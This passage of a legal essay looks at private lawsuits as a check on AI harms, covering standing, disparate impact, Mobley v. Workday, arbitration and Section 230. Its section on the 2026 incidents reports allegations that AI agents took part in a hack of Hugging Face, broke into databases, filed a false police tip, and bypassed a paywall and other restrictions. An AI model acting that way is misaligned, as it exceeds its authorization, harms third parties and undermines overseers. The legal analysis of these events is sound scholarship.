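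Title VI of the same 1964 Act forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, such as a state government or a hospital. Federal agencies wrote regulations under it that prohibited practices with unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Alabama gave its driver's license test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, who spoke Spanish, sued on behalf of others in her position. She won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to four in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). The majority held that individuals could still sue over intentional discrimination, but that Congress had never given them a right to enforce the regulations on unequal effects.

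*Sandoval* immediately affected other plaintiffs. Five days before the decision, residents of a mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhood in Camden, New Jersey, had persuaded a federal judge to stop a cement plant from operating because state officials hadn't considered the unequal effect of its pollution. After the decision, the residents tried another legal route, but an appeals court rejected it that December. The regulations were still valid, but only federal officials could now enforce them. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own regulations.

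Private groups may also be losing the right to sue under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits voting rules and electoral maps that discriminate by race. They had brought such suits for decades when a federal judge in Arkansas decided in 2022 that only the US attorney general could do so. The judge gave the Justice Department five days to join the case and dismissed the suit when the department declined. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states agreed with him. In dissent, Chief Judge Lavenski Smith pointed to at least 182 successful section 2 cases over forty years, only 15 of which the attorney general had brought alone.

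Two Native American tribes in North Dakota, which had already won at trial, then tried to get around the ruling with an older law that lets people sue over violations of their federal rights. The same appeals court threw out their victory in May 2025, but the Supreme Court put that decision on hold in July so that the tribes could ask it to hear the case. A federal appeals court in the South had decided in 2023 that private plaintiffs can sue, so whether voters can challenge a map could depend on the state they live in.

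People used a private right to sue under each law until a court said that right had never existed, even though the law's wording had not changed. A legislature that wants private suits to enforce an AI statute would need to say so expressly.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Sandoval brought a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice for its unequal effects. Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 100 pounds, a test that far more women than men will fail. If no job there involves lifting more than 40 pounds, the rule is illegal under Title VII even if the managers never considered how it would affect women. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it.

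This matters for AI because hiring software has no intent for a plaintiff to prove. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may rank women or older applicants lower even if no one intended it to.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Supporters of the order say the doctrine pressures employers to hire by race and sex to keep their workforces balanced. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The workers who had filed them lost the agency's free investigation but could still sue, because Congress had written the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

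Some people whose cases the EEOC dropped have tried to continue them without the agency. In 2024, after a long investigation, the EEOC sued the convenience store chain Sheetz over criminal record checks that excluded 14.5 percent of Black applicants and less than 8 percent of white ones. When the agency moved to abandon the case in June 2025, Kenni Miller, a rejected applicant, asked to take over the claim. Miller could start from figures the EEOC had spent years collecting, but applicants who complain about a similar practice today won't have such figures from the agency.

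The agency has also dropped cases of intentional discrimination. *The EEOC's Identity Crisis* (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026) opens with the case of Dylan Bringuel, a transgender person who took a job at a Holiday Inn Express in 2022. The EEOC sued on Bringuel's behalf in 2024 and asked to withdraw in 2025.

Private lawyers have less reason to take over disparate impact cases than almost any others. The damages Congress added in 1991 apply only to intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who proves disparate impact can get back pay, legal fees and an order to change the practice, but no damages for distress and no punitive damages. Farhang credits such damages with drawing more people into enforcement, but they are not available for the claims the government has given up. Large class actions can still pay, and the most important test of whether they can replace the EEOC concerns AI.

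### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software. All of them turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California for discrimination by race, age and disability.

Workday hadn't refused to hire Mobley, so he argued that employers had made it their agent by handing it part of their hiring decisions. He didn't allege that Workday was his employer or would have been, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him in 2024. That July, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because she found it plausible that the software took part in hiring decisions. Under her ruling, a company that supplies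 AI may be liable for discrimination even if its customers make the final choice.

On May 16, 2025, three weeks after the president's order, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Unlike an ordinary class action, this collective action covers only people who choose to join. She reasoned that the applicants could use the same evidence to show whether the software disadvantaged older people, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

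AI may help plaintiffs here. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out a class action by about 1.5 million women because thousands of store managers each made separate decisions about pay and promotion. If one program scores applicants at hundreds of companies, a single flaw in it might explain many rejections.

Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, so Mobley would probably have lost this claim in Illinois or Florida. Judge Lin rejected that view. In June she also allowed claims under California law, in part because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies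 In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let the company appeal the age ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

Judge Lin told the plaintiffs' lawyers in January that evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel" (Elletson, 2026, *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*). Mobley's case shows how much a private substitute for an agency may depend on one legal team, though an agency can also do poor work.

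In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

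Workday's filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), give the company's side of the case, but they show that the plaintiffs have learned which features to challenge. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built these features with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. If so, the applicants may be challenging several programs with many settings rather than a single program that would unite their claims.

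The plaintiffs also seem to know which employers turned a feature on. According to Workday, they applied to 112 that had and nearly 500 that hadn't, and they describe the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply. Workday takes this as a sign that its software made no difference. It could equally mean that applicants can't tell whether software was involved. Someone would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants in the two groups to find out which is right.

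The plaintiffs may not be able to make that comparison for age. Workday says that the data they obtained contains no ages, so their expert didn't analyze age, and that the expert wouldn't give an opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the collective. The filings don't show that the software treated older applicants fairly, and they give no figure for how many people it screened out.

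An agency willing to investigate could have asked Workday's customers for applicants' ages, or tested the software on pairs of résumés that differed only in graduation date. The EEOC can investigate employers, but under the president's order it no longer uses the legal theory that Mobley's age claim depends on. If Judge Lin breaks up the collective, each of the 15,000 members will have to decide whether to sue alone over jobs they might not have got anyway.

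## Standing to sue over a harm that has not happened

A private plaintiff in federal court must first prove standing, which is hardest to do when the harm is still in the future. Derek Mobley could show the court more than a hundred job rejections when he sued Workday. Someone who wants to prevent an AI disaster has no injury to show yet, though an agency could act without one.

### How certain the harm must be

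The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). It has three parts:

- Injury: the plaintiff has suffered a real, personal harm or is about to.
- Causation: the harm comes from the defendant's conduct, not from the independent choice of someone outside the case.
- Redress: a ruling for the plaintiff would probably repair or prevent the harm.

The plaintiffs in *Lujan* failed to show an imminent injury. Two members of a wildlife group had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see endangered animals, and they feared that American-funded projects would wipe the animals out. They wanted to go back but had no date in mind, and the Court held that hoping to return some day was not enough.

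The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They often spoke to likely targets of that monitoring, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone had listened to their calls, and spending money to avoid an uncertain injury didn't count as an injury itself. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

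In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court treated claims for money differently from requests for court orders. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let the 1,853 people whose flags had been sent to other businesses collect damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the risk of disclosure to a business was not enough. The Court added that a person who faces a serious and imminent risk of harm can still ask a judge for an order to prevent it.

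Other decisions have been more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state argued that it would lose coastal land because the agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Those cars produce only a small share of the world's emissions, but the Court accepted that regulating them would reduce a catastrophic risk "to some extent". It also gave Massachusetts special consideration as a state, so a private landowner might have lost.

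The most useful precedent for people worried about small risks is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), from the federal appeals court in Washington. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that allowed continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Estimates put one person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule at between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to get it, and the court held that this was enough for standing.

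That reasoning is less secure now. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to grant standing based on the statistical likelihood that the government's actions would affect some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members. Rusch's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Wilderness Society Challenge to ARA Regulations* quotes the requirement that the threat to a plaintiff be "actual and imminent, not conjectural or hypothetical". The Washington court had also become stricter by 2007, when it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm in a case that the consumer group Public Citizen brought over tire-pressure monitors.

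In most of these decisions, courts give much more weight to how likely the harm is than to how bad it would be. Shavell's formula multiplies the two, so a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people is as bad as the certain death of 1,000. A court that requires a certainly impending injury might still dismiss a suit by the 100,000, even though it would hear one by the 1,000.

### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

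In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who had no lawyer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which had not yet started running. The collider is a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash particles together at very high energies. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer. They feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, turn the planet into an exotic form of matter called a strangelet, or produce hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles that would set off a runaway reaction.

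Wagner and Sancho also had to identify a law that someone was breaking. They chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal projects. Winning would only have paused American involvement while officials wrote a report.

In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, finding that the collider wasn't a major federal project. The United States had paid $531 million toward it, less than 10 percent of the total, and helped build 38 of its roughly 1,890 magnets. The country had no vote on the council of CERN, the European organization that runs the collider. Government lawyers had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, but Gillmor didn't need to decide that. She acknowledged that the scientific debate was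 "of concern to more than just the physicists" but wrote that it belonged in the political process.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), upheld the dismissal on standing instead. Wagner, who brought the appeal, failed all three parts of the test:

- Injury requires "some credible threat of harm", and Wagner had shown only that the experiments might have bad consequences.
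- CERN had proposed and built the collider and controlled it, so the lack of an American environmental report would not be what destroyed the Earth.
- An order against the US government wouldn't stop CERN, which was not a party because the plaintiffs had never properly served it with their complaint.

By then the collider had been running for months.

Wagner failed the second and third parts of the standing test mainly because he had the wrong defendant in court. Someone who sued OpenAI in San Francisco wouldn't have that problem. The first part would matter more, and someone suing over AI has better evidence for it than Wagner did. In a brief filed by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), physicists including two Nobel Prize winners argued that the collider claim was speculative and not credible. By contrast, the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could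 cause a catastrophe.

### How a judge could weigh the end of the world

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) notes that suits in Europe failed too. CERN had immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to halt the collider in a short email that gave no reasons. Since no court had examined whether the collider was safe, Johnson tried to work out how a judge could assess its safety.

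The usual methods don't help much. A judge can't check the physics, and every qualified expert has a personal stake because they fear for either their career or the planet. American courts also prefer scientific theories that can be tested, but the plaintiffs' theory could be confirmed only by destroying the Earth.

Comparing costs and benefits doesn't settle it either. Judge Richard Posner had tried this for an earlier collider on Long Island. He assumed $2.1 billion in research benefits, $1.7 billion in costs, and a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of an extinction that he valued at $500 trillion. In billions of dollars, the result was

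2.1 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −0.1

Johnson raised the estimated benefits to $3 billion, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and calculated a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's allowance for future generations, but the gain is still about $0.95 billion with it. Neither set of guesses is obviously better, so a judge could justify either decision.

Johnson proposes that the judge examine the people who say the project is safe. The judge would ask whether their theory is defective, whether they made a mistake in applying it, whether they fell into groupthink, and whether their careers and ambitions influenced them. Courts regularly investigate such questions, and they can compel people to testify and hand over documents.

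The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have shown that the chance of a mistake matters a great deal when the stated risk is tiny. Suppose experts put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' estimate.

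CERN fared poorly under this approach. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but by 2001 new theories suggested that CERN's collider could. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned that in 2004. By 2008, CERN was relying on a third argument. Johnson thought this history deserved a judge's attention but took no position on whether to stop the collider.

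One worry is that almost any ambitious research would look bad under such an examination. The Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 and has done the Earth no harm, so an injunction would have delayed a major discovery without preventing any harm. Johnson himself warned that courts could let frivolous objectors halt any science too complicated for a layperson to follow.

Johnson's method would partly work for AI. A judge could compare a developer's claims about containment with its record of escapes, and read the internal messages of the staff who approved a test. But CERN said there was no risk, so the judge only had to decide whether to believe it. Frontier developers admit to some risk, and the method doesn't help a judge decide how much risk is acceptable.

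### The neighbors of a nuclear plant

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed people who lived near two planned nuclear plants to challenge the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The Court based standing on the effects of normal operation, since the plants would warm two lakes and release small amounts of radiation. It accepted that the plants would probably not be built without the Act, so striking it down would prevent those effects. The Court ultimately upheld the Act. It expressly avoided deciding whether the possibility of a nuclear accident was an injury, so the case does not establish that people can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened.

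People who live near an AI data center may be in a similar position. The NAACP's case against xAI, for example, concerns exhaust from the turbines that power one. If Congress ever limited AI developers' liability, neighbors of a data center that depended on the limit might have standing to challenge the limit. Getting an order about the AI itself would be much harder, because a judge who finds that a data center pollutes the air will tell its owner to stop polluting, not to stop training a model.

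### What a court order requires beyond standing

A plaintiff with standing still has to persuade the judge to issue an order. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about whether Navy sonar harmed whales, the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. The Navy won because the Court gave great weight to its need to train sailors. The Justice Department has already made a similar argument for xAI.

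The plaintiff also needs a legal rule that the defendant is breaking or about to break. Johnson imagines a worldwide agency that sets binding safety standards for particle accelerators. A plaintiff could easily get an injunction against a collider that violated one. Without such a standard, the plaintiff has to ask the judge to forbid carelessness before it has hurt anyone. Courts rarely do this, partly because the carelessness may never injure anyone and partly because the police or a regulator can usually deal with the danger.

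Courts do sometimes agree to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm, and Johnson's best example dates from 1946. A Kentucky coal company was removing the underground pillars that held up a mountainside, and a railroad feared a landslide onto its tracks. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a slide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court reversed the decision, admitting that a disaster was unlikely but writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

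The railroad's case is an encouraging precedent for anyone worried about AI, but it was simpler. The railroad ran trains under a particular mountain and knew which company was weakening the slope, and the judge could tell that company to leave the pillars alone. An order not to train a dangerous model would be much harder to write. Federal judges must describe in reasonable detail what they forbid, so someone would have to define "dangerous", choose tests and check the results for years. A judge could appoint a monitor to do this, but that would amount to setting up a small agency for one company.

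### Who sued over the 2026 incidents

By the fall of 2026, some people could complain about what AI models had already done, not just what they feared. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI didn't discover it until days later. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

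In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI in California state court over the attack on Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, calls the case a landmark. The group says OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit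 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

Hugging Face, the victim with the clearest injury, does not appear to have sued, while a group that wasn't hacked is asking for the order. Hugging Face may prefer to settle the matter privately with another company in its industry, and a system that relies on private suits can't make a victim bring one.

### Four possible plaintiffs

The table applies the federal test to four people or groups who might sue a frontier developer.

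| Plaintiff | Injury | Causation | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured user | Yes | Usually | Damages, but an order only if the harm is likely to recur |
| Owner of a website that an AI agent attacked | Yes, if the attack did damage | Yes, if the owner can trace the agent | Damages, but an order only if another attack is likely |
| Resident who fears a catastrophe | Probably not | Only for the risk that this developer adds | Doubtful, because rivals would continue |
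| Group worried about a model used only inside its developer | Probably not | Hard to show from outside | Possible, if the order covers the model |

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man with diabetes to halve his insulin, and he ends up in the hospital. He can sue for damages, but he may not be able to get a court order requiring the company to make the chatbot safer for everyone else. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop asked a federal court to restrict chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages for the past choking but not the order, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. A user who no longer trusts the chatbot would also have difficulty showing that it is likely to harm him again.

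The 2026 incidents show how much the second plaintiff's case depends on the damage. Hugging Face had an intruder in its servers, which is a real injury even without the cleanup costs. If Claude avoided a fee for Georgia's data, the state lost money, and even a small loss counts. The University of New Mexico would have less injury to show if the attack on its library failed, unless it spent money responding. Philadelphia probably suffered no injury worth suing over because, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam. An owner seeking an order against future attacks would have to show that another was likely. Hugging Face could argue that a site full of AI models is an obvious target, but a florist could not make that argument about its website.

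The resident has a better case than Wagner did. The complaint quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, which is 50,000 times the 1-in-200,000 risk that was enough for standing in *NRDC v. EPA*. But the figure in that case measured the extra risk from one rule, while Amodei's covers the whole future of AI, has no date attached, and doesn't separate out the risk that any single model adds. The fact that everyone faces the same danger is a less serious objection, because the Supreme Court has allowed suits over widely shared harms that are concrete for each person, as death is.

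An order against one developer would also leave the others free to continue. *Massachusetts v. EPA* helps the plaintiff here, because under that decision an order that only reduces a risk can be enough for standing. The developer would reply that stopping a careful company could let a reckless one take the lead, which would increase the risk.

The group's position resembles that of the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. It suspects that developers are secretly doing something dangerous but can't prove that it threatens any particular member, and developers keep most details of their internal models secret. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can hurt outsiders before its developer releases it. But the group would probably find out only after an attack, when any member who had suffered damage could sue, as the website owner could.

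### The attempt to halt frontier development

State courts don't have to follow any of these federal rules, which come from the US Constitution's limits on federal judges. *State Citizen Suits, Standing, and the Underutilization of State Environmental Law* (Flynn and Barsa, 2022) found that seventeen states have broad provisions that let people sue over violations of state environmental law, and that states have generally relaxed their standing rules over the past fifty years. But many state courts still require an injury that sets the plaintiff apart from the general public, and legislatures have added other obstacles. Massachusetts, for instance, requires at least ten residents to sue together.

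California's rules matter most for AI because several leading developers are based there. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable models and to bar AI systems from researching such models autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

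ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. This argument would probably fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that medical groups opposed to abortion couldn't establish standing by spending money to oppose the agency's rules on an abortion pill. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits are using, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. But in 2023 the state's highest court held that a doctors' association met this requirement because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The time had to be spent countering the policy, not just preparing a lawsuit.

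The companies could try to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found no standing would generally have to send it back. In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, though for reasons unrelated to standing, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

Even if they have standing, the nonprofits must show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

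- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Existing law clearly forbids only the hacking. The nonprofits are asking a judge to make rules for the other practices that an agency or legislature would normally make. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. That doctrine is flexible and might cover the other practices, but it would give the judge little guidance on which conduct to prohibit.

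Florida made a similar request in September, when it asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models after the filing and won't resume until it has more safeguards. The threat of an order may have led to the pause before any judge ruled, but OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including the attack on Hugging Face. The request also came from an attorney general, not a private plaintiff. As of mid-November, no judge had ruled on Florida's request or the nonprofits'.

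## Missing rights to sue, legal shields and arbitration

A plaintiff with a real injury can still lose before anyone examines what an AI system did. Sometimes only officials may enforce the law the company broke, or a statute protects the company from liability. Users may also have given up their right to go to court when they opened an account.

### What reaches federal court

For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) collected 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI was part of the dispute. A language model sorted most of them by subject, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50 by hand.

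| Main subject | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in the legal process, such as filings written by a chatbot | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including claims that companies misled investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The rows after the first cover 342 opinions about AI products or the companies that make and use them. Intellectual property accounts for 39 percent of these and harmful conduct for 11 percent. Even the 38 opinions on harmful conduct include some disputes that a safety regulator would never handle, such as one company's complaint that another had used its AI service without paying.

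Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the 342 opinions, companies in 138 and government bodies in 21. Only 37 involved class actions. Companies were the defendants in 265 and most often faced claims over consumer protection or intellectual property.

Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. Of roughly 990 incidents, 261 involved unsafe or failing AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the court opinions. Another 147, or 15 percent, involved discrimination or systems that worked worse for some groups, compared with 6 percent of the 342 opinions.

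This gap doesn't measure how many valid claims the law blocked. The database includes events that nobody would sue over, and many recent incidents haven't had time to produce an opinion. Cases that settle early leave no opinion either. The study also omits state courts, where people have filed most of the chatbot injury suits.

Yu and Hutson report that companies often defeat claims by challenging standing or invoking an arbitration clause, but they don't count how often this happens. More generally, they find that people sue where existing law gives them a clear claim, so people often sue over the data a company collected to build a system, even if the harm came from the system's behavior.

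### Laws that only officials can enforce

State legislatures often let individuals sue to enforce statutes. Diego Zambrano and colleagues found more than 3,500 provisions allowing such suits in the laws of the fifty states, according to The Regulatory Review. But California, New York and Illinois left enforcement of their frontier AI laws to their attorneys general. Since *Sandoval*, federal courts have rarely added a right to sue that a legislature left out.

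Facial recognition laws in Illinois and Texas show how much the choice of enforcer can matter. Both require a company to get consent before it records the shape of someone's face. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets the person sue for $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

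Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over software that recognized people in photographs. The company settled for $650 million, and in 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Texas has had its biometric privacy law since at least 2009, but its attorney general didn't bring a case under it until 2022, after Facebook had abandoned the system. Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024.

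The Illinois law also shows how private suits can expose a company to damages far greater than any proven harm. In 2023 the state's highest court decided that the restaurant chain White Castle had broken the law each time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 workers, who hadn't shown that the scans harmed them. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award.

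California followed the Illinois approach for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Its law took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, among other duties. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law is too new to show whether these suits make chatbots safer.

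It is also too early to judge the frontier laws, since California's took effect at the same time and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. So far they have mainly produced safety plans and incident reports. A private right of action might achieve less here than it did in Illinois because outsiders can't see whether a developer followed its containment plan, whereas people usually know whether a company asked for their consent.

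Californians may be able to sue over violations of the frontier law even though it gives them no right to do so. The state's Unfair Competition Law, which the four nonprofits are using against AI developers, lets private plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes. In 2013, California's highest court confirmed that they can do so even if the other statute gives them no right to sue. They can get a court order or their money back, but not damages. A judge might still decide that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce the frontier law.

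Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, proposes that Congress let the agency in charge of a statute decide whether private people may enforce it. The agency is likely to know where extra suits would help and where they would disrupt its own work, and it can revise its decision faster than Congress can. But this requires an agency in charge, and frontier AI doesn't have one. It would also let an administration block private suits it disliked, as the Justice Department tried to do in the NAACP's case against xAI.

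### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. If someone defames you on Facebook, you can sue the author but not Facebook. Some courts have extended the protection to software that decides what users see. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had promoted the group's content. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims. Yu and Hutson point out that the court therefore never considered whether the algorithms had contributed to the attacks. In 2024, another appeals court read the protection more narrowly and let a mother sue TikTok over videos that its algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter.

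Chatbot developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity because the law doesn't protect a company that helped create the harmful content, and a chatbot generates its own answers. A developer might have a stronger claim if the chatbot had only quoted a website.

Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose son had died. It didn't raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems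 as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

Older cases about books may help developers defend against these suits. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the information in a book isn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. A developer whose chatbot gave the same bad advice would cite that decision. The plaintiff could argue that the developer, unlike a publisher printing an author's work, built the system that wrote the advice and could have tested its answers about mushrooms.

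Section 230 and the First Amendment are much less useful as defenses when an AI agent acts on its own. Breaking into a server with stolen credentials, for example, is neither speech nor content posted by a third party. These defenses are therefore bigger obstacles for people harmed by a chatbot's words than for victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary says developers would be liable for defective designs and for failing to warn of dangers. Classifying AI as a product would likely rule out Section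 230 as a defense, according to the National Law Review.

### Arbitration

Many companies' terms of service require users to bring disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. For years, OpenAI's consumer terms have included an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, though new users could opt out within 30 days.

Courts generally enforce contract terms that require arbitration and bar class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, an amount few people would go to arbitration over. California law would have let them bring a class action despite the contract, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule.

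Defenders of arbitration say it is quicker and cheaper than court, which may be true for a user with a simple claim worth a few thousand dollars. Lawyers have also learned to file thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees before anyone had heard a case. But arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent, so other developers may learn nothing even if claimants win repeatedly.

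An arbitration clause binds only people who agreed to it, with a few exceptions. The dentist whose records a worm destroyed never accepted the developer's terms, so he or she could go straight to court. This somewhat limits how much arbitration clauses weaken lawsuits over AI, because bystanders most need to sue.

A user's arbitration agreement does not always bind the user's family. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had insisted on arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and states differ on whether a dead user's agreement binds relatives who sue over the death.

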